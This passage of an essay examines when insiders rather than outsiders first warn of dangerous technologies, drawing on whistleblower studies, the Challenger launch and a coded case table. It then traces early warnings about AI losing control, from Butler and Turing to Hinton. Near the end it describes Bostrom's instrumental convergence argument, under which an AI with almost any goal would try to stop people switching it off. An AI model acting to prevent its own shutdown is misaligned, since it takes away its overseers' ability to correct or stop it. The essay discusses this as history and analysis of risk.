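Most of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were well established when they first reported. Their average age was 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and at least a third were executives. But the sample leaves out people who stayed silent, so this does not show that established people are more willing to speak.

Rank did not protect these insiders from retaliation. Between 57% and 67% suffered it (the range reflects cases with incomplete records), and between 43% and 57% damaged their careers by speaking. At least 43% had feared retaliation beforehand, which concerns C, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said, which concerns q. At least 87% seem to have had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge.

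The employees who exposed corporate fraud fared worse. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, people other than the company's own management or board exposed 152 frauds. Employees exposed 26 of these, more than any other group. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change greatly. George Galatis, an engineer who had raised a safety problem at the power company Northeast Utilities, said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

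About half of the named employees held executive or senior finance posts. This may have little to do with job security, because people in those posts see the accounts, while an equally brave trainee may have nothing to report.

Money seems to have changed behaviour more than legal protection did. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the sample studied by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 7 of the 17 frauds in health care (41%), compared with 19 of 135 elsewhere (14%). The difference remained after allowing for how heavily the government regulates an industry and how many layers of management its companies have. Rewards do not seem to have encouraged baseless accusations. In health care, 13 of 30 lawsuits (43%)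 failed the researchers' test for a serious case, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries.

In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection against dismissal for employees who report fraud. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, but only five of the cases came after the law, so the drop could easily be chance. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job does little to make up for colleagues' hostility, and that the law does not protect a whistleblower's chances of promotion. Winning in court may not restore a career either. Hoke, in *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be 'Ethical Resisters' To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences*, describes Carolyn Phinney, who won $1.246 million but was left unemployed and with post-traumatic stress disorder.

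The rewards for whistleblowers in health care would be hard to copy for warnings about a new technology. Those rewards are a share of the money that the government recovers. When someone warns of a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, in a technology that no law forbids, the government has no money to recover.

### The fear of a false alarm

In most of these studies, the whistleblower saw wrongdoing that had already happened. People who warn of future danger also risk being wrong, which is the R in the cost model. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that scientists who raise the possibility of catastrophe may face disapproval both for sounding like doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Data on such dangers is scarce, so these scientists have to speculate.

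Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, tested how much this matters in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never came. Half could warn only under their own names, and half could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Fear of blame averaged 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously.

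A second study varied the odds while keeping the expected deaths almost the same. Some of the 539 participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others a storm with a 99% chance of killing one million. Those who imagined the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 versus 3.24), as the cost model predicts. With R at 20, as for the junior scientist, the expected cost of being wrong is 19.8 for the unlikely storm and 0.2 for the likely one, though a warning about either would be worth about the same.

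In one study, researchers asked 500 experts who had published at leading machine learning conferences about warning of two dangers from AI. One was unlikely but severe, the other likely but moderate, and both were equally important to prepare for. The experts worried more about being criticised for raising the unlikely, severe danger (3.56 versus 2.96). In another study, judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified if the danger had not materialised, although the person giving it could not have known that it wouldn't.

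These effects are modest, and the participants were imagining their choices, with no job or reputation at stake. Psychologists often object that such answers are weak evidence of real behaviour, although Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that researchers repeat this objection to whistleblowing studies without much evidence for it. The safest conclusion is that the fear of looking foolish is widespread, but how often it silences an insider who has real evidence is unknown.

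People in Caviola's experiments were also much more willing to warn if others had already done so, because they would share the blame. This changes the volunteer's dilemma, in which each insider has a reason to wait for someone else and the first to speak bears most of the risk. Once one has spoken, a second warning is less risky, and it may still help if people ignored the first. With a joint letter, such as the Berg letter that eleven people signed in 1974, nobody has to go first. Someone acting alone may be able to reduce the risk of blame by saying at the outset that the danger is unlikely, since participants blamed mistaken warners less when they had done so.

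A false alarm can also make the next warning less useful. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a shepherd for whom a wolf would be a hundred times as bad as a warning, and neighbours for whom it would be only about ten times as bad. If one alarm in twenty is real, the shepherd should keep calling, but the neighbours should stop coming. An insider who cares about preventing harm may therefore keep quiet about a doubtful danger to save their credibility for later, and this applies equally to people with permanent jobs.

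### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets because cold weather had made the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, too stiff to work. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned of this danger the night before.

Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, had inspected the boosters from a cold launch in January 1985 and found that gas had got past the first of the two rings. That July he wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, warning that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol formed a team to work on the seals, but its members complained that they got little support.

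On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol held a telephone conference with NASA that included more than thirty people. The engineers advised against launching with the joint colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers attacked the evidence, and Thiokol's staff asked to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

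The engineers did not take their warning further that night. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. About three weeks after the accident, Boisjoly and a colleague, Bob Ebeling, anonymously described the conference to National Public Radio. McDonald told the commission about the engineers' objections, and Boisjoly gave it his memos. Thiokol took responsibilities away from both men. After members of Congress protested, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly fell ill from the stress and left the company, and some of his colleagues shunned him. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

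In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that engineers had accepted growing damage to the rings through a series of decisions that each followed the rules and seemed reasonable given the one before. Many people believed that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan had begun with a similar suspicion. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When it did, engineers at NASA and Thiokol investigated, ran tests, and concluded that the joint had enough margin and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. They then treated damage of that size as normal, and when worse damage appeared, they went through the same process and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

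Thiokol's engineers had taken part in these decisions, so on the night before the launch they were arguing against their own earlier conclusions. Their evidence also looked weak, since gas had leaked on a launch at 75°F as well as on the cold one. They had mistakenly compared temperatures only for launches with damaged seals. The commission later looked at all 24 launches and found damaged seals on all four with the joint at 63°F or colder, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. A chart of all the launches might have persuaded NASA, and Thiokol already had the data.

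If Vaughan is right, most of the silence about the O-rings had little to do with fear, because the people involved had learned to think the danger acceptable. That is a failure at the second step of the three-step test, where insiders judge a danger. Some of those who did speak said later that managers had put them under heavy pressure, and Vaughan does not deny it. She argues that the pressure worked because the joint's long record of survival had already made the managers' position seem reasonable.

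### Speaking and speaking openly

The Thiokol engineers who objected that night knew the joint best, but they had less power than the vice-presidents who overruled them. If job security made people more likely to speak, the objections should have come from the top of the company. Senior people, however, had more reasons to agree with the customer. The engineers' knowledge of the seals and their low tolerance for a risk they could not measure seem to explain better than job security why they spoke.

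How they spoke fits the cost model better. Boisjoly wrote memos inside the company, argued in a closed meeting, talked to a reporter anonymously, and spoke under his own name once a presidential commission questioned him. The danger stayed the same, but what he stood to lose by speaking and his chance of being heard changed with the audience.

Studies of larger groups partly support this. Vadera and colleagues found that long-serving employees tend to report inside the organisation, while newcomers are more likely to go outside it. Newcomers have less invested in the organisation, and they may not know the internal channels or have enough influence to be listened to. Other studies found no effect. For example, *Predictors of external whistleblowing* (1998) asked 248 adult students on business courses about reporting outside an organisation, and found that their answers were related to supervisors'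 support but not to length of service or age.

A secure place in an organisation does not make people more likely to speak publicly, and it may make them less likely to. Someone with a long career at a company has influence there, so an internal warning is more likely to help. They also have a pension and friendships that they could lose by going to a newspaper. Security that does not depend on the employer, such as savings, another job offer or a reputation in the wider profession, should make people more likely to speak publicly. Studies of whistleblowing usually measure rank and length of service, so they mostly miss this kind of security.

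Employers also influence whether people report internally or externally. In Dungan and colleagues' survey of federal employees, organisational factors such as training in how to report were the only significant predictors of that choice. Moral concerns predicted whether employees reported at all.

On this evidence, career security weakly predicts whether insiders speak, but it better predicts whether they do so under their own names. Higher rank is associated with reporting in several studies, but senior people also know more and expect others to listen. Many people with insecure careers do speak, usually to a supervisor, anonymously, or after they have left. Their warnings leave fewer traces than public, signed ones, so a list of famous warnings will overrepresent secure people even if security has no effect on willingness to speak.

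## Which explanation fits the historical cases best?

Pollack and Boisjoly objected before any outsider did, and both risked their standing by doing so. Crutzen, who had no part in the weapons programme, warned about the smoke from a nuclear war before the weapons scientists did. To find out which of the four conditions separates cases like these, we need to code them all by the same rules.

### Coding the cases

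A technology counts as new if almost nobody outside a laboratory had used it or come into contact with it when the first warning came. It counts as secret if a government or company was keeping research on it from outsiders. The last two columns describe the person who warned or, where an outsider warned first, the insiders who could have done so. A question mark means the coding is doubtful. The atomic bomb has two rows because physicists warned of two separate dangers.

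The table counts only the access people had before they discovered the danger. If the discovery itself counted as inside knowledge, everyone who warned first would be an insider. Molina and Rowland are therefore outsiders, though a reader who regards atmospheric chemists as insiders to CFCs could reasonably disagree.

| Case | Who warned first, and whom | Insider? | New? | Secret? | University post? | Secure career? |
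|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1971 | Pollack, to Berg | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | No |
| Gene drives, 2003 | Burt, to other scientists in print | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Mirror bacteria, 2010 | Church, to magazine readers through a journalist | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Atomic bomb (chain reaction), by 1935 | Szilard, to British officials | Yes | Yes | No | No? | No? |
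| Atomic bomb (burning the air), 1942 | Teller, to fellow physicists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | Yes? |
| *Challenger*, from 1977 | NASA engineers, to their managers; in 1985 Boisjoly, to a vice-president of his company | Yes | No? | Yes? | No | No |
| Asbestos, 1898 | Deane, to the British government | No | No | No? | No | Unknown |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Lenz and McBride, separately, to other doctors | No | No? | Yes? | No | Unknown |
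| Exxon and warming, 1965 | President Johnson's science advisers, in a public report | No | No | Yes? | No | Unknown |
| CFCs, 1974 | Molina and Rowland, to readers of a journal | No? | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Nuclear winter, 1982 | Crutzen and Birks, to readers of a journal | No | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

Thalidomide is the hardest case to code because it was a recent drug that many pregnant women had already taken. Coding it as "not new" because of that use comes close to coding it by the outcome, since outsiders learn about a drug through patients. The rule is still usable because a historian can establish who had taken the drug without knowing who gave the warning.

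The *Challenger* case is hard to date. According to the presidential commission on the accident, NASA engineers began writing memos about the booster joint and its seals in 1977, before the shuttle had flown. The table codes the case as of 1985, when Boisjoly warned about damage found after flights. The technology would count as new if the case were coded as of 1977.

The last column has the weakest evidence. The entries for Burt and Church rest only on their university posts, and Teller's rests only on the fact that his colleagues listened to him. For the five cases that outsiders exposed, we would need to know which insiders noticed the danger and what they stood to lose.

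### Is any condition necessary or sufficient?

A condition is necessary if it was present in every case where an insider warned first, and sufficient if an insider warned first in every case where the condition was present.

As the table codes the cases, no single condition was necessary for insiders to warn first. Novelty comes closest, since five of the six insider-first cases involved a new technology, and *Challenger* would be the sixth if the table coded it from 1977. Four of the six lacked secrecy, three lacked a university post, and three lacked a secure career. All six technologies were either new or secret, but *Challenger* fits only if the seal data held by NASA and Thiokol counts as secret. Being new or secret was not sufficient, because three of the technologies in the outsider-first cases were also secret.

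Neither novelty nor university employment seems to be enough to make insiders warn first, though the table suggests that both are. In it, insiders warned first about all five new technologies, and in all three cases in which they had university posts. But each row describes a single moment, and every technology was new once. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the start of asbestos mining in Canada to 1879, CFCs were new around 1930, and thalidomide went on sale in 1957. The makers of these three are not known to have raised an alarm in those early years. The bird flu experiments of 2011 also count against both conditions, because the work was new and Kawaoka did his at a university, yet outsiders objected first.

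Insiders may have stayed silent in those early years, or there may have been nothing yet for them to report. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes institutional ignorance, in which somebody in society has the information but decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, in which nobody has it. Insiders can end only institutional ignorance by speaking up. Ignorance about CFCs before 1974 seems to have been societal, since according to the agency nobody had realized that an ozone hole was possible. The agency still thinks people could have been more careful, because CFCs were known to be artificial and long-lasting and would obviously spread everywhere.

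Secrecy alone is not a sufficient explanation, as nuclear winter shows. Outsiders can also get round secrecy once people fall ill. When an asbestos manufacturer refused the American doctor Irving Selikoff access to its records, he used trade union records instead. Of 392 workers he examined who had at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis.

Nobody can test whether career security is sufficient from these cases, because its column is empty wherever insiders failed to come first.

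### Cases that differ mainly in one condition

The warnings of 1942 and 1982 both concerned what nuclear explosions would do to the atmosphere, and in both years the weapons scientists worked in secret for the government. In 1942 no bomb existed, and the weapons physicists raised the danger themselves. By 1982 bombs had existed for 37 years, their rough numbers and sizes were public, and outsiders raised the danger first. This supports the novelty explanation, but the relevant expertise had also changed from nuclear fusion, the physicists' own subject, to smoke, which was outside their field.

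In both the *Challenger* and Exxon cases, company employees wrote memos to their managers about a technology that was no longer new. The known warnings about the seals before the accident came from engineers at NASA and Thiokol, whereas Exxon's scientists were twelve years behind a public report. The obvious difference is that NASA and Thiokol had the damaged seals, while scientists anywhere could study carbon dioxide, so whether an organisation keeps its opinions secret seems to matter less than whether it holds the only evidence. A joint in a rocket booster also interests far fewer outsiders than the climate does, so the engineers might have been alone with the problem even if NASA had published everything.

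No two cases in the table differ only in whether the insiders worked at universities. The three cases with university insiders are all in biology and all involve new technologies, so any of these three factors could explain why insiders warned first. A comparison within the asbestos case comes closer to isolating the effect of employment. Three in-house studies by Turner Brothers, a British asbestos firm with a factory in Rochdale, looked at deaths in the district and found no evidence of lung cancer among asbestos workers. The company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study its Rochdale workers. Gee and Greenberg report that he found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among those exposed for 20 years or more, and that his results appeared in 1955 although the directors had tried to suppress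 them.

Doll had the company's co-operation but was not its employee, and he found what its own staff had missed. But he was also much better at statistics than they were, so his independence may have mattered more for getting the result published than for finding it.

Career security is easier to compare within a case than between cases, because people in the same case know roughly the same things. It fits the difference between Pollack, who objected privately and never sent his letter to the journals, and Berg, who had an established reputation and signed a public letter. It doesn't fit what happened at Thiokol, where the engineers objected and the more senior Lund gave way.

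### Few, famous and copied

The table has only eleven cases, all of them famous. Sundaram (2023) describes a prominent narrative in which scientists themselves raise the alarm, with Oppenheimer and Szilard among its best-known examples. Historians are more likely to write about cases that fit a familiar story, and a danger that insiders noticed and kept to themselves may never have been written about. Even for the cases it includes, the table leaves out insiders who raised no alarm, such as the researchers who telephoned Berg for materials without having thought about the risk.

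The cases are also not independent of one another. Scientists who warned about gene drives and mirror bacteria knew what had happened at Asilomar, and Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* describes the echoes of that meeting as still felt in biology. Katja Grace interviewed Church, for example, for a study of whether scientists at Asilomar really had foreseen the danger and acted on it, as the popular account has it (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The interview took place after the article on mirror cells, so it cannot show that he had Asilomar in mind in 2010, but he clearly knew the story. People outside biology have imitated Asilomar too. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare the meeting with the work of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, held its own invitation-only conference and later called for a pause in research.

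An insider who warns of danger can even find a model in fiction. A panel in Cranor's chapter mentions a company doctor at Chisso, the Japanese chemical firm that poisoned Minamata Bay with mercury. He was harassed and drew support from Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*, in which a town turns on a doctor who reports a health hazard.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that novelty had nothing to do with who warned first. Five of the eleven cases involve new technologies, and there are 462 ways to choose five cases from eleven. In only six of those ways do all five fall among the six cases in which an insider came first, so the chance of such a neat pattern is:

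6 / 462 = 1.3%

If the three biology cases count as one, there are nine cases, three of them new, and the chance rises to 4/84, or 4.8%. The two atomic bomb warnings are also related, since Teller had joined Szilard's campaign for secrecy before he worked on the bomb. Also counting those as one leaves eight cases, two of them new, and raises the chance to 3/28, or 10.7%.

Changing a single doubtful coding has a similar effect. If thalidomide counts as new, the chance of a pattern at least this strong is 31/462, or 6.7%, even with all eleven cases kept separate. Coding *Challenger* from 1977 instead would make all six insider-first technologies new and lower the chance to 1/462, or 0.2%. Nobody drew the cases at random, so these percentages are not a proper statistical test, but they do show that the support for novelty depends heavily on treating related cases as separate evidence.

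### What other collections record

Three existing collections of warnings might make up for the small number of cases, but their compilers were mostly asking other questions.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* comes closest. The first volume, published in 2001, has 14 case studies. The agency asked the case authors when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did, what action or inaction cost, and what lessons followed. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) add a question about where the knowledge came from. None of these questions covers who employed the people who gave the warnings or what those people risked.

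Most of the early evidence in the two volumes came from people who had been harmed and from those who examined them. Scientists knew by 1897 that benzene poisons bone marrow, and doctors documented a skin disease caused by polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals) in 1899. Regulators made little progress on either until the 1960s and 1970s. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol was likely to harm health. For several decades afterwards, according to the European Environment Agency, nearly all the research came from industry or industry-funded scientists, and independent researchers did not challenge the results until the 1960s.

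This is weaker evidence that outsiders warn first than it looks, because most of the cases are what the agency calls false negatives, in which somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. An insider whose employer listened and fixed the problem would not appear in such a collection, and neither would Asilomar.

Workers in the volumes are also hard to class as insiders or outsiders. In 1899 a man with lung disease told Montague Murray, a London doctor, that ten people had been working in his asbestos factory's carding room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. He had learned this through his work, and the public did not know it. If he counts as an insider, insiders were aware of the danger at least as early as Deane, but Murray did not report his remark to a government inquiry until 1906, and the inquiry did not check it. Workers could also be wrong.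 Some pointed to the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as proof that asbestos was harmless, overlooking the workers who had died.

For their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy started with disasters and looked for experts who had predicted them and been ignored, Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. They call such people Cassandras. Their examples include an accountant who reported Madoff's fraud and Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who had concluded before Hurricane Katrina that the New Orleans levees were inadequate. InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* adds Yukinobu Okamura, a seismologist who warned Japan's nuclear regulator about a tsunami at Fukushima two years before it happened.

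These people were experts, but the accountant did not work for Madoff, and van Heerden did not build the levees. Their cases are weak evidence about new technologies, because experts can study storms, earthquakes and suspicious investment returns from outside.

Clarke and Eddy also propose a "Cassandra Coefficient", which rates the warning, the decision-makers, the person warning and the critics. According to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017), it is meant to assess the risk that decision-makers will ignore a current prediction, so it was not designed to predict who speaks first. It may not assess that risk well either. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), an investor applied it to the Madoff case. He rated the person warning high but the warning itself and the critics low, and concluded that he would have given the case fairly low priority. He also objected that thousands of people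 with similar skills warn that something is wrong with one company or another, and that he saw little difference between the accurate warnings and the mistaken ones.

The third collection, AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), lists twelve events in six industries, such as the Chernobyl accident and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, that activists used to argue for new policies. It gives each event's date, place, harm and consequences, but not who had warned beforehand. Its only entry on CFCs is the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, eleven years after Molina and Rowland's warning. AI Impacts acknowledges that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly. The list is useful for studying when the public becomes alarmed, but it doesn't show whether insiders were alarmed earlier.

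### A conjecture

The explanation that best fits the cases is that insiders warn first when outsiders can't get the evidence of a danger and at least one insider can tell someone influential without suffering much for it.

Novelty and secrecy can both keep evidence from outsiders, either because none of them has yet encountered the technology or because an organisation holds the only measurements. A university post or a secure career can make speaking less risky, but so can raising the concern in a private telephone call to the scientist in charge or in a memo that is part of the job. That is why Pollack and Boisjoly could warn before any outsider did, even without secure positions.

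The first half of the conjecture is close to a truism, since outsiders cannot warn about something they have no means of knowing. The second half predicts that insiders who hold such evidence and can easily report it will usually do so, but the table tests this poorly because it leaves out insiders who stayed silent. The conjecture also comes from the cases it explains, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

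Requiring that the insider have no stake in the work would make the explanation fit the cases less well, because Burt, Szilard and Boisjoly all warned about their own work. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, however, reports Berg's observation that scientists at Asilomar acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own.

The bird flu experiments count against the conjecture. Fouchier and Kawaoka had the evidence before outsiders did and were free to speak, but others raised the alarm. A defender could reply that the two researchers did not think the work too dangerous to publish. The conjecture would then have to allow for insiders who misjudge a danger, so it would predict less than it seems to.

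A clearer counterexample would be a company in which several scientists recognised a danger that outsiders could not see, could have reported it safely, and said nothing until people fell ill. Minamata might be one. Chisso knew that it was discharging methylmercury and could have known that this was probably the cause of the disease, according to the European Environment Agency, but it hindered research and kept using the process until 1968, twelve years after the disease was officially identified. The harassment of its doctor suggests that speaking up was risky there, which would explain the silence without contradicting the conjecture. If Chisso's records showed that other employees understood the danger and could safely have told their managers but never did, the conjecture would fail.

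## Who warned first about AI?

Most warnings about AI since 1951 have concerned loss of control, the danger that machines more intelligent than people will stop doing what people want. For most of that time, the warnings rested only on an argument that anyone could follow, and nobody held secret evidence like the damaged seals at NASA and Thiokol.

The first to make the argument was an outsider, the English writer Samuel Butler, who wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 to ask what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* quotes his advice to declare "war to the death" on machines and destroy every one. Butler may not have been entirely serious, and there were no technical insiders then because computers did not yet exist. But Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two early computing experts who raised the danger, both cited him.

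### Turing on the radio

Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the computer before anyone had built one, raised the danger of thinking machines twice in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, he said, they would still feel humbled as a species. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing called this a "new danger" that could cause anxiety.

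The second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), explained how machines might get that far. A teacher would train the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would record its past choices and their results, and look them up when it next had to choose. Once this method worked, Turing thought, machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage people should expect the machines "to take control", as they do in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

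Turing was an insider in all three senses. He was an expert, he was helping to build one of the first computers, and he knew about wartime code-breaking machines that were still secret. His warning did not depend on those secrets, and it is doubtful that it was an alarm, since he asked nobody to do anything. He also thought the danger was distant. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that in a radio discussion in January 1952 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance of passing for human under unrestricted questioning. The BBC put his audience at about 100,000. Some listeners replied that thinking was a gift from God to man. The talk that ended with machines taking control was hard to find until a philosophy journal published it in 1996.

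### Wiener and the man from IBM

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was adapted from a lecture he gave to a scientific meeting in Chicago on 27 December 1959. His main evidence was a program for playing draughts (checkers), developed at IBM. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it reviewed earlier games, worked out which weights would have best matched the wins, and used those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who programmed it.

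Wiener concluded from this that the designer of a learning machine cannot foresee what it will do, and that if the machine is also fast, people may not know until too late when to turn it off. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realised he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games to launch missiles might likewise win on points but destroy the country it was defending. If people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

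Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In the passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Newspapers reported the reassurance too. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over the world.

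Samuel's reply missed part of the argument. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. It does exactly what the programmer specified, and the harm comes from the difference between what he specified and what he wanted. Samuel could be right that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, and the owner would still go bankrupt. The two men really disagreed about whether people could notice and correct such a mistake in time. The draughts program was poor evidence for either man on that question, since nobody needed to stop it in a hurry.

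The exchange is a rare case of a university scientist and a company scientist disagreeing about the same machine. The university scientist warned of danger and the company scientist denied it, as one would expect if employment explains who warns. But Samuel knew the program far better than Wiener did, and he held the same opinion after he retired from IBM in the 1960s and moved to Stanford. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel contrasted this with a complacent 1952 paper in which Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited. But Wiener was already worried in 1949, when he drafted an essay for *The New York Times* warning that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to ask. According to Freethink,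 the editor rejected two drafts.

Wiener was an insider by expertise, but he did not work for the program's developer and relied on other people's reports of how it played. During the war he had worked in secret on a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun. Afterwards he decided to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity", according to his autobiography, quoted in Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017). In 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, that automation could cause mass unemployment. He also refused defence funding, so he was left out as military money built up cybernetics at MIT and the University of Illinois, and MIT chose someone else to run its new unit. Refusing the money seems to have hurt him more than warning about machines did. He was free to say in U.S. News & World Report's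 interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude.

### Good's proviso

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes, may have spoken of extinction a few months before Wiener's lecture. In his IBM talk *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "explosion" would lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser uses this lecture to mark the arrival of both the intelligence explosion and the need for human-friendly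 goals.

Good expanded the idea in a paper that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965, when he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good (1966) called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention man need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. He told IBM's researchers about the danger but still recommended building such a machine. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out both the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building one early.

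### The subject passes to outsiders

Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point about control, and that remained true for decades. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes those who did worry in that decade as social critics, such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, who feared that people were coming to serve their machines. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus* showed computers turning on their makers. Meanwhile, computer scientists were building machines that recognised patterns or learned, often with money from the US Navy and Air Force.

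Insiders may have felt little alarm because the machines of the time could do so little. Someone whose program struggled to recognise a spoken word had little reason to fear that it would take over, and Turing's estimate of a hundred years left plenty of time. If so, they failed at the judging step, but reasonably, because those who knew the argument could see how far their own machines were from satisfying its assumptions. Money may be another explanation, since Wiener had refused it, but that is a guess.

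The people who developed the argument did not build AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion and state that the institute aims to reduce the risk of one causing a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a much larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A machine with the goal of making bottles and one with the goal of curing cancer would both do better if nobody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that.

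Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was an AI insider in any of the three senses, though by 2014 they had thought about loss of control for longer than almost any computer scientist. They resembled the toxicologists whom Powell compared with the makers of nanomaterials, but unlike toxicologists, they had nothing to test.

Stuart Russell was the first leading AI researcher to take up their concern prominently. He teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook, so he had the expertise, but he didn't work for a company training the most powerful systems. His 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* begins with Szilard's night at Columbia in 1939. Russell recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and that Szilard thought of the chain reaction less than a day later. He reasoned that experts who put the danger from AI centuries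 away might be wrong as well.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research on neural networks that current AI systems are built on. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had behaved responsibly.

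He said he had long believed that machines more intelligent than people were decades away, but no longer did. He had assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would improve them, but large language models persuaded him that these models might already have a better way of learning than brains do. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different material and then share what they learned by combining the changes in their connections, whereas people can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking or writing. A large model also stores far more facts than any person, in far fewer connections than a brain has.

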